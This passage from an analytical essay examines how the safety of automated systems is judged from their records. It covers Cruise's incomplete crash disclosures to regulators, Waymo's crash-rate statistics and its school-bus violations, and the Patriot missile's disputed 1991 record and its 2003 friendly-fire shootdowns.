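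| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing. Cruise's employee said that he offered the video by phone; the commission's analyst denied it | No. Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, without faults, as many as six times | Yes. They noticed the second movement and asked about it |

In the last meeting, Cruise again volunteered nothing about the dragging, but the video worked and the officials saw the second movement after one viewing. A Cruise employee who was also watching for the first time compared the movement to a "jolt of lightning". Since it was easy to see when the video worked, the connection faults probably explain much of why others missed it.

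The way Cruise presented the crash may have contributed too. Its staff talked mainly about the Nissan, and a DMV official asked for a replay to study the pedestrian's behaviour. NHTSA's officials saw the video stop before the car moved again, but they ended their meeting by thanking Cruise with the words "Video worth 1000 words".

Cruise's staff knew that the account given to regulators was incomplete. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked. Afterwards, another lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Nobody called NHTSA or the DMV to explain. According to one employee, a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting said the team was "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

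Federal rules also required a written report within a day, including "post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted it and sent it for approval to both of those lawyers, among others. The final version changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and did not mention that the car had dragged her. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise said there was nothing to update. It disclosed the dragging in the third, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

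### What the review found and what Cruise admitted

Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had tried to mislead regulators. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA on the same day that it was trying to hide it from the DMV. This is a good argument against an organised plan to hide the dragging, but weaker evidence about individual employees, who may have been content to stay silent once officials had failed to notice.

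The lack of proof that Cruise meant to mislead does not show that it was honest. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that Cruise paid for the review. The lawyers did not interview any of the regulators, and an examination of the engineer's computer did not show which video he had played to the DMV.

In November 2024 Cruise reached a settlement with federal prosecutors. It accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The record was the written report that left out the dragging. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

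The review and the settlement mostly concern different acts. In its summary of the review, Cruise applied the finding about intent to the oral briefings, and prosecutors accepted that technical problems had interrupted the video shown to NHTSA. But the review also considered the written reports and found no proof of intent there either, so it conflicts with the settlement about the reports. To avoid a trial, a company may admit more in a settlement than a court would have found. Still, the admission is a reason not to read the review as clearing Cruise.

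Cruise's treatment of the press is easier to judge. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, calls it the "undeniably egregious part" and argues that at some point it became intentional. Staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately hours after senior communications staff knew that it had not. Cruise may have had "no obligation to share anything with the press", as its head of communications wrote, but it had already given reporters a false account.

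### The end of the robotaxi business

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days. Vogt resigned, and the company cut almost a quarter of its workforce.

The fines were small for a business worth around $30 billion in early 2021. Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 in the Public Utilities Commission's case, after first offering $75,000. In December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

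### Depending on the company for the record and its meaning

Officials had relied on Cruise's data well before the crash. San Francisco complained that the public could see only a redacted version of Cruise's operating data because the company had claimed confidentiality. The commission then dismissed the city's own incident reports as "anecdotes" and asked for more systematic data, which Cruise was in the best position to supply.

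The car's cameras and logs held the most complete record of the crash, and Cruise controlled them. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, which may have learned of it from Cruise's video. Waiting for officials to ask questions was a poor way to inform them, because officials who didn't know the car had moved again had no reason to ask why.

Even a complete video would not have explained why the car pulled over. Officials needed the software's data and someone who could interpret it to learn that. Exponent also worked from information from Cruise, though it inspected the car and examined the recorded data itself. Independent access to the logs would have reduced this dependence on Cruise.

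In its written answer to the Public Utilities Commission on 19 October, Cruise said that after the impact the car "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition (MRC) by pulling out of the lane". "Minimal risk condition" is the industry's term for a safe, controlled stop. Cruise attached the full video, but its description did not mention that the woman was under the car.

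## Waymo's crash record and what it leaves out

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo publishes its mileage, which lets outsiders calculate its crash rate. In July 2026, researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers.

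A performance record compares what a system did in real use with how much it was used. Waymo's record is far longer than Cruise's was, and it supports much of the trust passengers place in the cars. But it did not show that the cars were illegally passing stopped school buses.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021, an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact, so the database includes a report of a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone. Directly comparing the companies' reports with police-reported crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

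*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the 1,692 reports that companies filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because companies sent updates and partly because Cruise and its owner, GM, each reported every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 more because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or nothing had happened that most people would call a crash. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

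The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of these to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted all 159, or 22% of the total, as crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of the 159, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver in it.

Waymo's cars had driven 49.957 million miles without a driver by then, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

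### How far chance and judgment could change the result

Crashes depend partly on luck, so the same cars on the same streets might have had 55 crashes or 75 instead of 64. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49.3 to 81.7 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes, and luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

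The researchers' judgment is a more serious concern, because they had to decide from short and often vague descriptions which incidents someone would have reported. But they dismissed 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor to report, and would have to be wrong about 139 of them, or 45%, for Waymo to match human drivers. They found signs of police involvement in 16% of all the incidents they dismissed. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, Waymo would have had about 113 crashes, which is still 44% below the human rate.

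The results differ considerably by city.

| City | Driverless Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is almost uninformative, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco, the 95% interval for Waymo runs from 1.0 to 2.3, and its upper end is just below the human rate. But that comparison was probably biased against Waymo. Crash rates are generally higher in dense areas, and Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding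 areas.

Waymo also did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest, compared with an eighth for the human drivers in the study. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, which reduces Waymo's advantage only from 68% to 67%.

### Limits of the comparison

Some of the study's gaps affect its injury figures more than its crash figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty and so had no occupants to injure, which helps explain why its injury crashes were 81% below the human rate. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were still driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated are down by about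 as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but an injury rate for occupied cars alone would be better evidence.

Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different kinds of street. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for both groups, so the researchers could not correct for this.

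Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists matter most for judging how a car treats other people, but driverless Waymos in the study had only one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but with three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times it.

Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating the average human does not make a car "safe", because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard, but it is difficult to apply because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

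David Harkey, the president of IIHS, kept his claim close to the evidence in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), saying that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The researchers worked independently, but Waymo supplied the mileage and most of the crash descriptions, nearly all of which were partly redacted. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, so the researchers could not calculate comparable rates for Waymo's rivals, and the 68% figure applies only to Waymo.

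### Waymo's own count

Waymo's latest figures cover much more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company calculates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places. The counts below are derived from its published figures, and rounding makes some of them approximate.

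| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These figures provide most of the information on pedestrians and cyclists that the IIHS study lacked. They include every crash in which the Waymo was hit or hit something, regardless of who was at fault. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

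The expected numbers depend on assumptions, however. Waymo raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the expected human count would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Some adjustment is surely right, but Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure, which is national, may not fit its cities.

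The choice of comparison area matters even more in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, whose rate it puts at 6.71 per million miles after weighting towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the larger urban area was about 1.3. If we raise that to account for unreported crashes and compare it with Waymo's rate of 0.67, the reduction is about 64%. All these comparisons favour Waymo, but by different amounts.

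The company's publicity is less careful. Waymo (2026) announced in September that "the data is unequivocal: at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Waymo got this number by subtracting 183 crashes from 1,024 and assuming one injured person per crash. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the number falls to about 513, so 841 is an estimate, not a minimum.

A person deciding whether to take a Waymo across Phoenix still has strong evidence that it is less likely to crash than an average driver. The IIHS researchers and Waymo used different methods, and both found a large advantage. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, also found 86% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers in recent car models, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come simply from having newer cars. The evidence is weaker for freeways, which Waymo's comparison also omits,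 and for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in October 2026.

### Why claims about deaths need so many miles

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so a record long enough to compare crash rates may be far too short to compare death rates. Companies reported no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos through the end of 2024, but that only limits how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles with no fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

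For 50 million miles, the upper limit is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. The record through 2024 therefore could not rule out that Waymo's cars were almost three times as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

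The cars would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper limit down to the human rate, and twice as many to show that their rate was less than half the human one. A single fatal crash would raise the first requirement to about 215 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires about 275 million miles without a death.

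Waymo's total is now about that large, but the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. It recorded three such crashes where 58 were expected, a reduction of between 85% and 99%, allowing for chance. The count may be incomplete for recent months, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has obtained the police report. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths too, but a fault that rarely caused crashes could go unnoticed for a long time, even if most of those crashes were fatal.

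Waymo also cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations covered only situations in which people had failed, so they cannot show where the software would fail and people would do well.

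### Old miles and new software

The rule of three assumes that the same system drove all n miles, but Waymo changes its software regularly. Its totals combine every version since the start of the driverless service. The company defends this by saying that most of the miles are recent, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' systems when studying a technology such as automatic braking.

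Combining versions is reasonable for estimating the average effect of Waymo's cars so far, but it is a poor way to detect that a new version is worse. Suppose that older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and that a new version drives 10 million miles with twice that rate. The combined rate rises only to 0.70, which would be easy to miss. Even someone who examined the new version separately would see about 13 injury crashes instead of the expected 7, and might attribute the difference to bad luck.

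Waymo's figures show no sign of a general decline in safety. An earlier edition, covering 170.7 million miles through December 2025, implies about 122 injury crashes, or 0.71 per million miles. Over the next six months, the total grew by about 100 million miles and 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million miles. The later total adds Atlanta, so the two periods are not perfectly comparable.

Waymo considers more than past mileage when it releases new software. It says it checks each version against set criteria and has a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders can't tell from the crash totals how well those checks work for rare situations, such as meeting a school bus with its stop signs out.

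### The school buses of Austin

American school buses flash red lights and extend stop signs while children get on and off. In Texas, as in other states, drivers approaching from either direction on an undivided road must stop and wait. In the autumn of 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped buses. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

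NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo told the agency that on 17 November it finished installing a software fix on all affected cars. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the update, so the cars stayed on the road.

Violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, described one in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

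The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, one of the people who advise the cars without steering them. Another car drove past the bus. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past with the bus's stop signs still out. A car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers broke the same law within about a minute, so the incident does not show that people are reliably better at this. The software had also done the harder part. It had stopped, recognised that the vehicle might be a school bus, and requested help instead of relying on its own guess, which Cruise's car had not done after hitting a pedestrian. But it then treated one person's answer as sufficient, though waiting would have taken only a few minutes and a mistake could have killed a child. Passengers and pedestrians depend on the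 software, staff and procedures together, so a car that rightly requests help has still failed if it acts on a wrong answer.

### Why the crash rate missed the violations

Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The illegal passes therefore added no crashes to Waymo's record, and the miles on which they happened slightly lowered its crash rate. Waymo's figures for Austin through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. These figures and the school district's complaints can both be accurate.

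Waymo's cars could have kept illegally passing stopped school buses for years without the fault showing up in crash statistics. Suppose that one illegal pass in 5,000 ends with the car hitting a child, which is an invented figure. The 25 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta would then have had about a 1 in 200 chance of causing such a crash. Finding the fault required counting illegal passes and dividing by the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus, not by miles driven, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting one.

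Austin found the violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the violations. He thinks Waymo's cars may have been ten times worse than human drivers at obeying this law. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and nobody can say much more without a count of how often the cars encountered buses.

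Koopman also sees a problem for Waymo whether the fault was old or new. If it had existed for years, Waymo either failed to notice it or did not act on it. If it was new in the autumn of 2025, Waymo had driven the many millions of earlier miles with software that behaved differently, and the record from those miles did not predict the fault.

A reader of his post asked whether cars that do worse in a few rare situations might be worth accepting if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. They would be if the only alternative were having no Waymos, but the company had other options. The Austin school district had asked it to stop operating while school buses were running, and it refused. It could also have put safety drivers in the cars at those hours or avoided the places where buses stop. Any of these would have kept most of the benefit, so the low crash rate is a good reason to have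 Waymos in Austin but does little to justify running them past schoolchildren before the fix had worked.

Crash rates may be slow to reveal other faults of this kind. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

### The investigations since the recall

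On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the school-bus fix was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

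Both statements could be true. The later violations may have happened mainly between November and March, which would mean that the first fix failed but a later one may have worked. Eight months without a citation is good evidence of improvement, at least in Austin, where cameras catch offenders. But schools were closed for part of that time, and unrecorded violations don't lead to citations. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since March and how the cars responded each time.

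The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, and Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years. The board is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating it separately. Unlike the illegal passes in Austin, the crash should appear in Waymo's safety figures, as one of the 183 injury crashes.

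## The Patriot missile in 1991 and 2003

In the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army's Patriot missile became the first system to defend against ballistic missiles in combat. Television showed explosions in the night sky, and officials said that Patriot had stopped nearly every missile it engaged, but after the war the Army had no record for Patriot comparable to Waymo's. Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

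### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. The radar detects objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, by its flight path and other characteristics. The battery also has an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which can send a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators see the computer's conclusion as a symbol on a screen.

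A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks this mode suited Safeguard much better than Patriot, which operates in lower, more crowded airspace. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against ballistic missiles in 1991 because the missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step.

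The interceptors used in 1991 flew towards the incoming missile, detected it with a small radar, and exploded near it, throwing out metal pellets. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) puts the lethal distance at 5 to 10 metres. If an interceptor found no target, it blew itself up after a set delay as a safety measure, so a miss could end with an explosion in the sky just as a successful interception did.

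### Explosions on television

About 80 of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries fired at least one interceptor at about 44 of them. Camera crews filmed many of these engagements, often from their hotels. A flash after a launch looked like a hit to viewers, but it was very weak evidence of one, because they would probably have seen a flash whether or not the interceptor hit the Scud.

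According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. On 20 January, a military spokesman told reporters that Patriots had destroyed all four Scuds aimed at Riyadh and that he had no reports of damage. One reporter replied that he had just come from a crater about ten feet deep, beside a building with its back blown out. Two days later, a Saudi spokesman suggested that a falling Patriot might have made the crater. These exchanges appear in Hildreth (1992), *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a review by a Congressional Research Service analyst.

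The Army lowered its estimate of the Patriot's overall success rate from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992. The last figure counted as successes some Scuds that the Army thought Patriots had only diverted or weakened. All three rates left out Scuds that no battery fired at. In the worst such case, in February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, blamed a software fault that stopped the Patriot battery there from tracking the missile (The Register, 2004).

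### What the Army's evidence could support

Patriot units did not routinely record their radar data, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. An operator could press a button to print what the system was tracking at that moment, but few did so during an attack. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer examined about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later. By then, people had often filled in the craters and taken away the debris.

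The Army often treated a lack of reported damage as proof that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. But a warhead might have exploded unseen in the desert or failed on its own. Witnesses reported that some Scuds carried only concrete.

Hildreth examined whether the Army's evidence supported its claims, not how well Patriot had worked. He found sufficient data for only one of the warheads the Army claimed to have destroyed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the Army's revised study and found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9% of engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, in another 16%. These two groups made up the 11 or so successes in which the Army had the most confidence.

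Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the system "would still record a kill" even if an interceptor exploded at up to six times the required distance, where it had little or no chance of destroying the Scud. The operators' screens could therefore mislead them, much as television misled the public.

GAO concluded that the data could not establish Patriot's true success rate, and the 9% is not an estimate of it. If hardly anyone collected evidence, there would be little strong evidence of success even for an excellent system.

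### Measuring misses on news film

The television footage was more useful for finding misses than for proving hits. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993), both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed 33 attempts to intercept 18 Scuds, about 38% of all the attempts in the war.

The footage ran at 30 frames a second, and a Scud typically moved about 70 metres between frames at the height where Patriots met it. Air stops the hot gas from an explosion almost at once, so Lewis and Postol could use the fireball as a fixed point. In the first frame that showed the fireball, they measured the distance on the screen between its centre and the Scud, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved on the screen between frames.

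For one Patriot fired over Riyadh on 26 January, the answer was about nine. If it exploded in the Scud's wake, as it appeared to, it missed by roughly 9 × 70, or 630 metres. The true distance could be smaller if the explosion was off to one side and the camera was pointed nearly along the Scud's path. But even at the least favourable angle that Lewis and Postol considered typical, the Patriot missed by more than 50 metres, several times the lethal distance. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the answer was at least about three. They saw a few Patriots hit Scuds, but found no unambiguous case of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

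The experts GAO consulted for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) thought television footage was an unreliable way to count hits and misses, partly because it lacked depth and had too few frames per second. Sullivan and his co-authors, an American Physical Society panel, later examined the technical objections and found most of them weak. The panel agreed that the footage could not give an exact miss distance. Because the picture is flat, an explosion can look closer to a Scud than it was, but not farther away. A large gap on the screen is therefore good evidence of a miss, while a small gap or an overlap proves little.

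Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, objected that Lewis and Postol's criteria made it almost impossible for Patriot to succeed. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, and Zimmerman was at the US State Department. By then, Lewis and Postol had extended their analysis to 29 engagements, which Stein and colleagues sorted by what they considered the best evidence of failure in each.

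| Best evidence of failure | Engagements | Stein and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 | Patriot failed |
| Every Patriot appeared to miss clearly | 4 | Unreliable; in two cases, recovered debris pointed to a hit |
| The Scud came out of the fireball apparently unchanged | 3 | Ambiguous |
| A flash on the ground | 12 | Ambiguous |
| Other reasons | 2 | Unsupported |

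Stein and colleagues raise a good objection to the ambiguous cases. A few fragments could pierce a warhead and stop it from exploding without knocking it off course. On film, the warhead would leave the fireball as the same moving dot, and it might still flash when it hit the ground at high speed. The physicists' panel thought that nearly all the flashes were exploding warheads, partly because the Army had reported only four duds. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army counted only duds intact enough to identify.

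The two cases with debris are harder to judge. Some of the debris had holes from Patriot fragments, and some had Patriot parts embedded in it. If the debris came from those engagements, the video method had twice mistaken a hit for a clear miss. But outsiders could not check whether it did, because the Army's scores for individual engagements were still secret. Damage to a Scud also does not prove that the Patriot disabled its warhead.

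The wartime claims were wrong even if Stein and colleagues are right about every disputed case. They accept that Patriot failed in the eight engagements that ended in extensive damage. If it succeeded in all the others, its record would be about 36 out of 44, or 82%, rather than the 41 out of 42 claimed during the war.

The true rate was probably much lower, at least in Israel, where investigators inspected the damage soon after each attack. Moshe Arens, Israel's former defence minister, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud there, while the US Army was claiming 40%. The rate in Saudi Arabia is less certain, and will probably remain so without the radar recordings.

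Hildreth reports that, according to the Army, Patriot's engineering tests against missile targets before the war were completely successful. But Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, which made them likely to break up as they fell. The interceptors then had to find a warhead at the front of a stream of debris, sometimes on a spiralling path. As with the missile flights to Kwajalein, the tests may not have closely resembled war.

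### Two friendly aircraft

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into its loss. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path fitted the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer, so they fired, killing both airmen.

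The battery would not have fired if the Tornado had answered its encrypted IFF signal. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

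The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, though *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

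The crew decided to fire at the Tornado because they trusted the computer's classification. The automatic mode contributed more directly to the second shooting. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check a target before a battery in automatic mode fired. In April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired once a launcher was ready.

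The interceptor was a newer type that steers itself into its target. Hawley thinks it searched for the missile, didn't find it, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official finding, that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

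### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, so this record does not show that the claims made in 1991 were correct.

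The board was much more critical of how Patriot handled friendly aircraft. The encrypted IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received too little information from other air-defence systems. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriots engaged. Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But American batteries made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. When real targets are this rare, even a very low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising threats, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

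Hitting a missile and telling it from a friendly aircraft are separate abilities. Even if Patriots had really destroyed 41 of 42 Scuds in 1991, this would not have shown how often the computer would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, because all 42 targets were enemy missiles. To measure that rate, the Army needed to count the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and how many of them it misclassified. Waymo's record had a similar gap, since miles driven could not show how its cars behaved around stopped school buses.

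Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, which was some evidence that they could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. But Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in that war. Later operational tests also showed that Patriots sometimes misclassified what they were tracking, and the crews' training did not cover this.

Hawley believes Patriot's apparent success in 1991 contributed to the deaths in 2003. In his account, it made the Army complacent and encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question. The Army then reduced the crews' training and experience. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that partly supports him. According to the briefing, officers controlling Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft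 had weakened.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because the Army ignored his 1992 paper warning about over-reliance on automation. Neither the summary of the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board's public summary lists Patriot's 1991 reputation as a cause, and a working IFF system would have saved the Tornado whatever the Patriot crew believed about their weapon. The reputation probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

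Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode, since a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators, but he wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust it. After 2003 the Army changed Patriot's software and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested new software in 2006, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

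## Ethical software and AI targeting in weapons

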